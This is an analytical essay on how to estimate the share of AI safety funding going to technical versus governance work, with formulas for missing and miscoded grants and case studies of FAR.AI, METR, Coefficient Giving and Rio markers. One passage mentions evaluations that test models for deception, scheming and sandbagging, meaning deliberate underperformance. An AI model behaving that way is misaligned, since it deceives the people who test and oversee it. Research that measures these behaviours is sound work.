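# Why the split between technical and governance work in AI safety is hard to measure

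## What the technical share measures and how errors change it

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. Most people in the field divide it into technical and governance work. Technical work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems themselves safer. Governance work, which includes advocacy, concerns the laws, policies, institutions and public decisions that shape how people build and use AI.

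The research group FAR.AI does mainly technical safety work. Its staff study deception by AI models and robustness, which is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the group announced plans to grow its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. In 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether an AI company is keeping its own safety commitments. This is governance work because it addresses the company's conduct rather than changing the model.

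People who ask how AI safety divides between technical and governance work are often about to commit money or years of their career. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and vet projects for them. The post is a recruitment appeal, and the money has not been pledged. Still, a new donor without an adviser is likely to rely on a summary figure. If 80% of existing money went to technical work, the donor might think governance was neglected; at 40%, they might favour technical work. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers for donors, would-be grantmakers and people seeking funds, gives a total for each funder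 but doesn't divide it between technical and governance work.

The split cannot determine where the next dollar should go. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says the organisation usually aims for each additional dollar to do equal good across its funds. How much good a dollar does depends on the available opportunities as well as on what others already spend. Early in 2025, the organisation's technical safety team concluded that progress now depended on funding and talent, and no longer on finding useful research approaches. A change like that is a reason to spend more on technical work whether the existing share is 40% or 70%.

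The technical share is technical resources divided by technical plus governance resources:

technical share = T / (T + G)

The technical share is T/(T + G), where T is technical work and G is governance work, both measured over the same period and in the same unit. If technical spending is $300 million and governance spending is $200 million, the share is 60%. The share can rise in a year when governance spending grows, as long as technical spending grows faster.

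The denominator of the technical share excludes anything that is neither technical nor governance work, but published percentages often have a different denominator. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts events in the field's history and puts technical safety at about 60% of them by 2024–2026, with another 6% for foundations and strategy. If the remaining 34% were all governance, the technical share of events would be 60/94, or about 64%. If some of it belonged to neither category, the share would be higher. A share of events also doesn't measure how funding or people are divided.

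### Money, people and computing power

The technical share of a field in a given year depends on which of three resources goes into the formula. Suppose a field has 100 full-time staff on each side, and a technical researcher costs $400,000 a year, including salary, overheads and computing, while a governance researcher costs $200,000. The technical share is then 50% of people but 67% of money. If spending were equal instead, only a third of the people would do technical work. These costs are invented, but any gap in cost per person makes the two shares differ.

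Timing further separates the share of money from the share of people. A grant usually enters the record when the funder awards it, but the staff it pays for may start months later and stay after that year ends. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for instance, offers funding for one to two years at a time. When one side of the field is growing fast, its share of money will tend to rise before its share of people does.

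Computing power fits the formula worst. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Comparing that 6% with a share of grants would not show that companies neglect technical safety, because the denominator is all of the company's research and development compute, including work to make models more capable, and does not include governance. Policy analysis and advocacy need hardly any computing power, so a true technical share of compute, T / (T + G), would be close to 100% almost anywhere.

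The 6% is a weak measure even of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports Anthropic's own caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage cannot represent the company's overall investment in safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives its purpose as providing the public, third parties and governments with a view of what happens inside AI companies. Outsiders can also check compute, which the company describes as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

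AI systems that do research are now making the three measures diverge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that nine Claude agents ran in parallel, from hypotheses to experiments. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A headcount would count the human attempt as two person-weeks of technical work and the far more successful one as almost nothing. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If technical work moves to machines faster than governance work does, the share of people doing technical work will fall while the amount of technical research rises.

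For most donors money is the natural unit, and the formulas below use it. They work equally well for people.

### Where the figures come from

Anyone estimating the share has four kinds of source to draw on:

- Grant databases list individual grants, usually with the recipient, amount and date.
- Funders' own totals give a year's giving in one figure, such as the rise in Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and yield a share only alongside a matching governance total.
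- Lists of organisations, with a staff estimate for each, are the usual basis for counting people.
- Company and government disclosures cover work that no grantmaker pays for.

All four leave things out, and all four require somebody to decide what each item is.

### When money is missing

Let C be the money an estimator has counted and s its technical share. Let H be the money the estimator has missed and m the technical share of that missing money. The counted technical money is sC, the missing technical money is mH, and the total is C + H. So:

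true share = (sC + mH) / (C + H)

Suppose C is $500 million, s is 50%, H is $100 million and m is 20%. Technical work then receives $250 million plus $20 million out of $600 million, or 45%, so the estimate of 50% was five percentage points too high. If m is 50% instead, technical work receives $300 million out of $600 million, and the estimate of 50% is correct even though the estimator overlooked a sixth of the funding. These amounts are realistic, since the 2025 figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million, although some money may be counted twice.

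Rearranging the formula makes the reason plain:

true share − s = (m − s) × H / (C + H)

The correction to the technical share is the difference in technical share between the missing work and the counted work, multiplied by the missing work's fraction of the total. If either the difference or the fraction is zero, there is no error. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points.

| Missing part of all money | Mix differs by 10 points | Mix differs by 30 points | Mix differs by 50 points |
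|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Estimators seldom know m, because calculating it requires the missing records. The bulletin's compiler worked from Coefficient Giving's public grants and said they did not know the total of its non-public AI safety grants, so for those grants even H is a guess. When H is roughly known but m is not, an estimator can find the range of possible true shares by setting m to 0% and then to 100%. In the example, this puts the true share between 42% and 58%. The width of that range always equals the missing part of the total, which here is a sixth, or about 17 points. If a source covers only half the money, the range is 50 points wide and rules out very little.

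Estimators sometimes know more about a source's coverage, the proportion of all relevant money it records, than about how the missing money divides between technical and governance work. Suppose each side receives $300 million, and a source records 90% of the technical money but 70% of the governance money. The source misses only 20% of the total, but it counts $270 million and $210 million, which puts the technical share at 56% instead of 50%. A source that recorded 70% of both would miss 30% of the total but give the correct share, because it would count $210 million on each side. A large database therefore does not guarantee a good estimate of the split unless it misses the same proportion of each side.

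### When people dispute the category

Some publicly disclosed funding is hard to classify as technical or governance. FAR.AI's announced funding pays for more technical researchers and for a new technical governance division, which will work with government institutes and think tanks to turn research findings into policy proposals. Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals likewise lists technical AI governance alongside policy, law and international coordination. Informed people will classify such items differently, and no further record would prove any of them wrong.

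The simplest honest treatment is to calculate the share twice. Call the undisputed technical money T, the undisputed governance money G and the disputed money D:

lowest share = T / (T + G + D)

highest share = (T + D) / (T + G + D)

With T at $220 million, G at $180 million and D at $100 million, the technical share runs from 44% to 64%. The 20-point width is again the disputed money divided by the total. Moving $30 million, a little less than FAR.AI's announced funding, from one side to the other of this $500 million total shifts the share by six points, so a single award can matter at this scale.

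Many estimators prefer to drop the disputed items and report T / (T + G), which is 55% in this example. That figure always falls between the two bounds, but it is not a neutral compromise, because it assumes that the disputed money divides in the same proportion as everything else (the omission formula with m = s). Someone who regards three tenths of the disputed money as technical should report 50%.

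The bounds are extremes, and hardly anyone would defend either one for every item on the list. Unlike a statistical confidence interval, they will narrow only if people agree on definitions, not if someone collects data on more grants.

### When items go in the wrong category

Miscoding differs from dispute in that the coder's label is wrong under the estimator's own definitions. For example, a coder who labels every grant by what the recipient mainly does would record FAR.AI's whole award as technical, including any part that the estimator's rules would assign to governance.

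Let s now be the true technical share, a the fraction of technical money that the coder wrongly calls governance, and b the fraction of governance money that the coder wrongly calls technical. Then:

observed share = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

The first term is the technical money correctly labeled as technical, and the second is the governance money mislabeled as technical. If a field has $500 million and the true technical share is 60%, then $300 million is technical and $200 million is governance. If a is 5%, $15 million of the technical money is mislabeled as governance. If b is 25%, $50 million of the governance money is mislabeled as technical. With both errors, the measured technical total is $335 million, and the observed share is 67%.

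Equal error rates cancel only when the true share is 50%. Otherwise, they pull the observed share toward 50%. If the true technical share of $500 million is 80% and both error rates are 10%, $40 million of technical money is counted as governance and $10 million of governance money is counted as technical, so the observed share drops to 74%. Misclassification also flattens trends, because any change in the true share is multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With rates of 5% and 25%, a true rise of ten points would appear as seven.

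An estimator who knows the rates can undo the damage:

true share = (observed share − b) / (1 − a − b)

For the 67% above, the correction is 0.42 divided by 0.70, which gives the original 60%. Researchers can estimate a and b by closely reading a random sample of grants and comparing the results with the first coding. The rates have to be fractions of money rather than of grants, because a coder who classifies every small grant correctly but misreads one large one has a low error rate by number and a high one by value. The correction becomes unstable as a + b approaches 100%, where the labels carry no information about the split.

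### Random error and bias

A larger dataset reduces random error but not bias. Random error goes in both directions, so much of it cancels out as items are added. Bias shifts the result in the same direction however many items there are.

If half of 200 equal-sized grants are technical and a coder has a 10% chance of misclassifying each one, about ten grants will be misclassified in each direction. The estimated technical share will typically be within about two percentage points of the true 50% (one standard deviation), or about one point with 800 grants. If a second coder classifies every technical grant correctly but labels 10% of governance grants technical, the estimate will centre on 55% however many grants there are. A larger dataset makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 50%.

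Real grants vary widely in size, so errors cancel less. The bulletin's 2025 figures give an average grant of about $26,000 for Manifund, an open funding platform, and about $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving. Suppose a $500 million total consists of ten grants of $30 million and 200 grants of $1 million, and half the grants of each size are technical. The first coder's typical error is then almost six percentage points, even though there are slightly more grants than before, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ten large ones. Checking those ten by hand would reduce the error more than adding hundreds of small grants to the table.

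Missing money more often causes bias than random error, because whether a gift is recorded can depend on who gave it and what it was for. Bias can also come from using a classification designed for another purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for deciding which uses of compute improve AI capabilities, so that governments or companies could limit them. They deliberately favor false positives, because wrongly counting a harmless activity as capabilities work would undermine the limit less than letting real capabilities work escape under another name. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for a limit that companies have an incentive to evade. But anyone who took safety figures from accounts kept under those rules would underestimate safety work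 at every company, and averaging across companies would not correct the error.

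## Deciding which work is technical, which is governance and which is neither

People can sort AI safety projects by method, purpose or recipient. Sorting by method depends on whether the staff run experiments and write code, or draft policy and talk to officials. Sorting by purpose depends on whom the result serves. Sorting by recipient depends on what the organisation calls itself, and is the quickest because one look at its website is enough to classify every grant it has received.

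The classification of FAR.AI's planned technical governance division depends on which of these rules is applied. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the group says the division will develop ways to verify AI developers' safety claims and create evidence-based standards. Much of that is research and engineering, so the division is technical by method. Its results are meant for policymakers, so it is governance by purpose. FAR.AI calls itself a research organisation that works to make advanced AI safe, so the division is technical by recipient.

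Defining technical work as research meant to make AI systems themselves safer classifies projects by purpose rather than method. Under that definition, a verification tool for regulators is governance work, however much mathematics went into it. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can see a project's method more easily than its purpose, and many projects have two purposes.

### Evaluations

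Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, covered three kinds of work on evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Applicants could build benchmarks (sets of test tasks) hard enough to take a world-class expert days. They could study how scores change with a model's size or with better prompting and tools. Or they could work out how independent testers can get access to a company's model as security requirements tighten.

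METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is one of the best-known evaluators. Its policy director, Chris Painter, describes it in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* as mostly dedicated to developing tests for dangerous capabilities. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. In 2024, while METR was hiring machine learning engineers to build tests of AI research ability, it also sent US government bodies formal comments on two draft documents.

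One reason to call evaluations technical is that those engineers need the same skills to build a good test as they would for other machine learning research. Researchers also need the results, because they can't tell whether a new training method has made a model less deceptive without measuring deception. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, includes tests for deception, scheming and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). AI companies also classify evaluations as technical work. The Frontier Model Forum's industry-backed fund aims to expand AI safety research, including independent, standardised evaluations, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

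Some evaluation grants seem to be purely research. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, a copy of a Coefficient Giving grant entry, describes three grants totalling $408,971 for a project led by Owain Evans. The project tests whether models have situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what they are and what circumstances they are in. The money pays for salaries, office space and compute, and the entry mentions no use in policy.

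However, a test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result, and that person often works for a government or sets company policy. Under an "if-then commitment", for example, an AI company agrees to take a specific step, such as pausing training, if its model crosses a capability threshold. Coefficient Giving argued that these commitments, and other governance approaches tied to what AI can do, rely on accurate evaluations. The announcement of the same call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, describes evaluations as "key inputs to AI governance".

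*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations depend entirely on regulation that requires outside audits and action on bad results. Since no such regulation exists, according to the post, people should advocate for it instead of building tests. A commenter replied that evaluators already at work make such a law easier to pass, because legislators would only have to make an existing voluntary practice compulsory. The post and the commenter disagree about whether evaluations are worth funding, but both place their value in governance, because they expect the benefit to come through law.

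That argument fits tests for dangerous capabilities much better than it fits Evans's project. A reasonable rule would count a test as governance if its main users are deciding what to allow, and as technical work if they are researchers trying to fix the behaviour it measures. The rule still leaves much of the work unclassified. METR serves companies, governments and other researchers, often with the same test, and a grant entry seldom records which of them the funder had in mind.

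The headings in Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals don't settle which work is technical and which is governance. Its AI governance call lists model evaluations as an example both of technical AI governance and of "frontier company policy", the practices that AI companies might adopt or have to adopt. Capability evaluations had a separate call until April 14, 2025, when Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then named, closed it and invited people with suitable proposals to send them to the AI governance and policy call. The technical safety call had a section on exploring sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, which is difficult to do without testing them. A benchmark proposal could therefore have arrived under any of the three calls, depending on its wording and the month. Calls for proposals are meant to show applicants where to apply, so they are weaker evidence of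 where the funder thinks the boundary lies.

### What the choice does to the total

The largest worked example dates from October 2024, when Thomas Barnes counted $28 million in technical safety grants by Open Philanthropy so far that year and found that 68% of the money, or $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. Someone who regards that work as governance would put the funder's technical grants at about $9 million, using the same records.

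How much the classification of evaluations changes the technical share depends on the governance total. This example assumes a total of $20 million, close to the $18.4 million that *A genealogy of AI safety* records for governance in 2023. If evaluations count as technical, the technical share is $28 million of $48 million, or 58%. It falls to $9 million of $48 million, or 19%, if they count as governance, and to $9 million of $29 million, or 31%, if they are left out. This one coding decision can therefore change the share by about 40 percentage points, more than most missing grants could.

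Barnes's count stopped in October, $18 million short of the funder's full-year technical total of $46 million. If that total includes everything Barnes counted, evaluations made up between 41% and 80% of the year's technical grants, depending on how much of the remaining $18 million went to them.

*A genealogy of AI safety* comes closest to providing a breakdown for 2025. It lists about $96.7 million for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025, but does not continue Barnes's series. About $76 million of the total is government money from Canada, Australia, the US and the EU. Only $1.5 million is from Open Philanthropy, compared with the $19 million that Barnes found in less than one year, most likely because the compilation records much of Open Philanthropy's giving as yearly totals or mixed technical grants, without specifying a research direction. It also lists no distributed grants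 for 2026.

If evaluations still made up 68% of Coefficient Giving's $157 million in technical grants for 2025, the classification of about $107 million would be in dispute. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage after the total more than tripled. The only way to find out is to read the grants one at a time.

### Technical governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. "Technical" refers to fields such as engineering and mathematics, and "governance" to the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The work can identify where policymakers need to step in, inform their choice between policies, and give them better means of enforcement.

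The paper sorts the field's open problems by capacity, meaning something that people governing AI need to be able to do.

| Capacity | What it involves | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Making model evaluations reliable |
| Access | Studying systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving third parties access to models |
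| Verification | Checking developers' claims about their systems | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft, misuse and tampering | Preventing the theft of a model |
| Operationalization | Turning laws and principles into technical procedures | Translating policy goals into requirements |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it affects | Predicting future developments |

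A second dimension is the target, which can be data, compute, models and algorithms, or deployment. The table divides the first four capacities by target, while operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply across all targets.

Workload classification is an example. A government might require companies to report any training run above a certain amount of computing, as a US executive order did in 2023. To check compliance, a cloud provider would have to know which of its customers' jobs are AI training runs, ideally without looking at their data. Reuel and colleagues ask whether patterns of processor use would reveal this, and whether a customer could evade detection by adding noise or splitting a job across several accounts. Solving this problem would make a reporting rule enforceable without making any model safer.

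Workload classification is governance if work is sorted by purpose. Reuel and colleagues treat all of technical governance as a subset of AI governance, and they separate it from AI safety research because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly. The argument for counting it as technical is based on who does the work. Their paper is written for technical researchers and research funders, and a chip security project has to recruit engineers whom an alignment group might also want. Counting by method is therefore useful to a donor who wants to know where scarce engineers are going.

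The border with technical safety is less clear than the definition suggests. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly improves safety or robustness unless it supports governance, but that exception is broad. Their open problems include building models that resist malicious modification and making models unlearn things. They also ask how analysis of a model's internals could improve people's understanding of its weaknesses, which interpretability researchers also study. Two laboratories could run the same experiment and be classified differently because only one of them intends to help a regulator.

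The authors also describe their six capacities as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. This is harmless in a research agenda, but anyone assigning money to these categories would need an extra rule for projects that fit two. Assessment is one of the six, so counting technical governance as governance also brings in much of the dispute over evaluations.

Sorting by recipient works badly for this kind of work. Bucknall worked on the paper while at GovAI, and five co-authors list GovAI as an affiliation, so a coder going by recipient would record their time as governance but similar work at FAR.AI as technical.

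### Field-building

Field-building covers the training, fellowships, offices and events that bring people into AI safety. The main reason for calling it neither technical nor governance is that its immediate product is people and contacts. Someone who finishes a fellowship may go on to alignment research, a government ministry or an unrelated job.

Some programmes nevertheless clearly support either technical or governance work, and it would be odd to ignore that when classifying them. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning engineering to people who intend to do technical alignment work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* puts Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grant to ARENA at about $1.04 million. Coefficient Giving's governance call offered money for programmes that train people for governance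 roles or help officials understand advanced AI.

Other programmes serve both fields. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach to help build and coordinate "the fields of AI safety research and governance". Splitting that money evenly between the two would be a guess. Attendance lists might support a better estimate, if the organisers kept them and were willing to share them.

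Open Philanthropy filed both ARENA and the FAR.AI events under capacity building for global catastrophic risks, not under AI. An estimate based only on the AI heading will miss them, but adding the whole capacity-building heading may bring in work on other risks. Training can also be funded within a research grant. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025 for a larger technical team, a technical internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. The entry gives a single sum for all of this and files it under AI. Most coders would call it a technical grant, so FAR.AI's teaching would be counted as technical work, while ARENA's is filed under capacity building.

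Leaving out field-building can still distort the technical share. If $220 million goes to technical work and $180 million to governance, that share is 55%. Adding $100 million of training, $80 million of it for future technical researchers, raises it to 60%.

Field-building is the biggest item in *A genealogy of AI safety*, at $326.1 million of $763.6 million in itemised grants, partly because the compilation counts Britain's £100 million (about $125 million) for its AI safety taskforce as field-building. It counts the budgets of Canada's and Australia's safety institutes as evaluations, which belong to its technical family of directions, while field-building belongs to governance and infrastructure. Counting the British money as evaluations too would move 18% of all the funding that the compilation assigns to a direction from governance and infrastructure to the technical family, without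 any change in the institutes' work.

### Forecasting, security and strategy research

Forecasting work estimates how fast AI will advance and what it will affect. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning* records a small example, $42,000 for a group led by Jaime Sevilla. Studying trends takes data and statistics, so the method is technical. Reuel and colleagues include prediction in ecosystem monitoring, which makes it technical governance. Coefficient Giving's governance call listed forecasting under strategic analysis, while *A genealogy of AI safety* puts it under foundations and strategy, a family separate from both technical safety and governance. Forecasters inform both technical and governance work, so "neither" seems the best default unless a particular client commissioned the forecast.

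Security work includes keeping thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving named this as a kind of technical governance and listed bug bounties for AI cybersecurity among the projects it might fund. The work can be counted as governance because a rule about who may use a dangerous model means little if anyone can steal it. But the daily work is engineering, much of it similar to how a bank protects its systems, and a stolen model behaves as it did before. Defending a model against users who try to trick it belongs with technical safety, because that defense changes how the model behaves.

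Strategy research studies broad questions, such as how an AI catastrophe might happen and how governments could respond. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, is a well-known example. Coefficient Giving invited this kind of work through its governance call, and the usual readers are people who make policy or plan research programmes. Strategy research that compares policies is governance work. Research into which technical problems matter most helps direct technical work but isn't technical work itself.

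Very little of this trouble extends to lobbying and campaign spending, which is governance by any of the rules.

The table applies the three rules to projects described above. Some of the entries are themselves open to argument, especially those for purpose.

| Work | By method | By purpose | By recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's technical governance division | Technical | Governance | Technical |
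| METR's tests for dangerous capabilities | Technical | Mostly governance | Neither: an evaluator |
| GovAI researchers' work on technical governance | Technical | Governance | Governance |
| Evans's situational awareness research | Technical | Technical | Neither: the grants went to host organisations |
| ARENA's training | Neither: teaching | Technical | Neither: a training provider |
| Sevilla's research on trends | Technical | Neither | Neither: the grant went to a host organisation |

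Five of the six are technical if classified by method, two if classified by purpose, and only one if classified by recipient. All six are hard to classify, so the three rules would agree far more often across a whole database. But the hard cases include some of the largest grants, and the choice of rule can also move a large evaluator's entire staff from one side of a headcount to the other.

### Four ways to handle mixed work

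In the $500 million example, $220 million is undisputedly technical, $180 million is undisputedly governance and $100 million is in some way both. An estimator can give the mixed work its own category, divide it between the two, tag it as both or calculate upper and lower bounds for each category.

The simplest option is to add a third category for mixed work. The result is 44% technical, 36% governance and 20% mixed, and coders don't have to claim more certainty than they have. The category works well for evaluations and technical governance, which most coders can recognise. But coders also tend to put every difficult case in it, and a reader who wants a two-way share still has to decide how to count the mixed work.

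A fractional split assigns part of each grant to technical work and part to governance. Splitting the mixed money in half gives a technical share of 54%. This method has the advantage that the total still adds up to $500 million, but the fractions need evidence. The published entry for FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant would fit a technical share of either nine tenths or six tenths. A planned budget or a count of staff on each team would provide the evidence, and a funder could ask for one in the application form.

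Since about 2000, donor governments have used "Rio markers" to tag foreign aid that supports biodiversity, fights desertification, limits climate change or helps people adapt to it. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who report this aid, defines the scores. An aim scores 2, or "principal", if the donor would not have funded the project without it. It scores 1, or "significant", if the donor had other main reasons but designed or adjusted the project to serve that aim as well. It scores 0 if someone checked and found the aim absent, and the score is left blank if nobody has checked.

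Each aim gets its own score, so a project can have two principal aims. If AI safety work were scored this way, a benchmark built for if-then commitments might score 2 for governance and 1 for technical safety, and FAR.AI's grant might score the reverse.

OECD coders also judge a project's purpose by the aim stated in its documents and ignore side effects. A health project gets the adaptation marker if it sets out to help clinics cope with diseases that climate change is making more common, but not if it treats the same diseases without reference to climate. Obeying environmental law is not enough to get a marker either. The same rule is usable for AI safety, where an interpretability paper does not count as governance just because its last paragraph mentions policymakers.

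Tags cannot divide money between technical and governance work. A score covers the whole activity, and the OECD notes that the markers do not track the exact amount of climate finance. If a coder gives FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant both tags and then adds the technical total to the governance total, the grant counts as $57.4 million. In the $500 million example, the technical tag covers $320 million and the governance tag covers $280 million, which add up to $600 million. The OECD tells users to subtract the overlap, so climate aid is aid marked for adaptation plus aid marked for mitigation, minus aid marked for both. This corrects the total but does not produce a technical share, since the overlap still belongs to both categories.

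Some donors convert the scores into spending estimates anyway, and the European Commission's *Short guide to the use of Rio markers* explains how. Any such method needs a weight for "significant". At 40%, for instance, FAR.AI's grant would count as $28.7 million of technical work and $11.5 million of governance, which adds up to $40 million from a grant of less than $29 million. Its technical share would be 71% however FAR.AI spent the money, because the share depends only on the weight.

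Aid statistics also use fractional splits. Alongside the markers, the OECD has purpose codes, which record the part of the economy or society that a project supports. A project can have up to ten codes, with percentages that must add up to 100. The rule for training is worth borrowing. Education or research for a particular sector is counted under that sector, not under education. ARENA would then be technical, and a fellowship for future policy staff would be governance. Only programmes that don't prepare people for a particular kind of work would still count as field-building.

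Lower and upper bounds for these amounts give the range already calculated, 44% to 64%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) uses the same method on a small scale, to separate AI from biosecurity and other causes rather than technical from governance work. It assigns one or two causes to each of 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for grants, based on their websites. Counting only the organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI gave $28.2 million, and adding every organisation that did some AI work gave $30.6 million. The gap is about 7% of the fund's total, narrow enough to be useful. A technical range for the same organisations would probably be wider, since far more groups combine research with policy than combine AI with biosecurity. Its best guess for AI was the midpoint, $29.4 million, which is equivalent to a fractional split at 50%.

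In the $500 million example, dropping the mixed money gives 55%, splitting it evenly gives 54%, and counting it in full on both sides and dividing by the larger total gives 53%. All three methods land near the middle of the same 20-point range because none uses any information about the mixed projects, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result.

The best method is probably to code each grant by kind of work first, with separate categories for evaluations, technical governance and field-building, then tag it with each stated purpose and calculate the bounds from those. Barnes's count is still useful because it listed evaluations separately, so a reader who disagrees about where they belong can subtract them.

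### Whether to divide the field in two at all

Some work is disputed because technical and governance work depend on each other. A treaty limiting AI training would require a way to detect training, and a test for dangerous capabilities achieves little if no one has to respond to the results. It can therefore seem pointless to ask whether the field spends too much or too little on technical work. A better question would be whether particular problems, such as confirming the location of chips, have enough people working on them. A list of open problems like the one by Reuel and colleagues is a better guide to that than any ratio of technical to governance work. The OECD similarly regards overlaps between its markers for aid projects as a strength, because they show where projects pursue several aims together.

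This argument is right about evaluations and technical governance, and it is a good reason not to publish a ratio on its own. It is weaker for the rest of the field. A lawyer cannot fill a vacancy for an interpretability researcher, and a donor deciding between an alignment laboratory and a group that drafts legislation is choosing between technical and governance work. Finer categories have disputed borders too, as the overlap between evaluations and technical governance shows. People will also keep claiming that nearly all the money goes to one side, and even a range as wide as 44% to 64% is enough to show that this is wrong.

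The sorting rule has to suit the question. Someone planning a training programme for engineers should sort by method, because work on chip verification still requires engineers. Someone asking whether governments are getting the evidence and proposals they need should sort by purpose. Sorting by recipient suits neither question, but for many grants the public record contains only a name, an amount and a date.

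## Building a table of grants from public records

Most people who estimate the split start from the funders' own databases and make a table with one row per grant. To calculate the technical share, they need each grant's amount, its year and a description detailed enough to categorize it. The records of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, matter most.

A typical entry is short. *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. It records a grant of $2,160,000 over three years, awarded in April 2024 for general support, so it is not tied to a named project. It also names the programme behind the grant, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and notes a change to the amount in July 2025. It doesn't show the earlier amount, the payment for each year, or how much went to research rather than events or policy.

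Other funders record different details about their grants. Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database* includes each grant's duration. EA Funds runs several funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its public list gives the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the payout, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*. Its managers used to publish reports explaining their reasons for each grant, but these took a lot of time.

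One entry can also cover several grants. The entry for Owain Evans's research on situational awareness covers three, each to a different organisation. Longterm Wiki's copy lists the amount as $444,000 at the top and $408,971 in the description. The funder most likely revised the amount in September 2025 without updating the description.

### Grants that never appear

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases contain the "vast majority" of each fund's grants. The organisation withholds a grant in rare cases where publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments. In its privacy policy, Coefficient Giving says only that it publishes "many grants".

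Withheld grants are probably more often for governance than for technical work, since policy work is more likely to be politically sensitive than interpretability research. If so, public records overstate the technical share. For example, if half the money in public records goes to technical work and a tenth of all grant money is missing from them, they overstate the technical share by up to five percentage points.

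A second gap is that the grants database generally left out money that staff had advised donors other than Good Ventures to give. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, warned that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work. These other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds raised or directed in 2024 and, according to Coefficient Giving's CEO letter, more than $200 million of just over $1 billion in 2025. Both figures cover every cause, including malaria and farm animal welfare, so the proportion for AI could be much higher or lower. Each fund now has its own database, and the current publishing rules don't mention other donors' money.

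Recipients' announcements can fill some of these gaps, but they often describe grants that are already in the table. FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving. Two Coefficient Giving entries for that year already total $35.3 million: the $28.7 million award for research and related work, and $6.65 million for events and outreach in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. Adding the announcement to those entries would count most of the money twice.

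### Grants that appear late

Coefficient Giving usually publishes an entry for a grant within a few months of making it, though it sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. It asks grantees, in its guide *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, not to discuss a grant publicly until it has paid them. A backlog could delay publication further under the older rules in Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*.

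These delays have a large effect when giving grows quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone. At the start of November, its AI fund and its fund for cross-cutting work on catastrophic risks together listed only $287 million for the whole year, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

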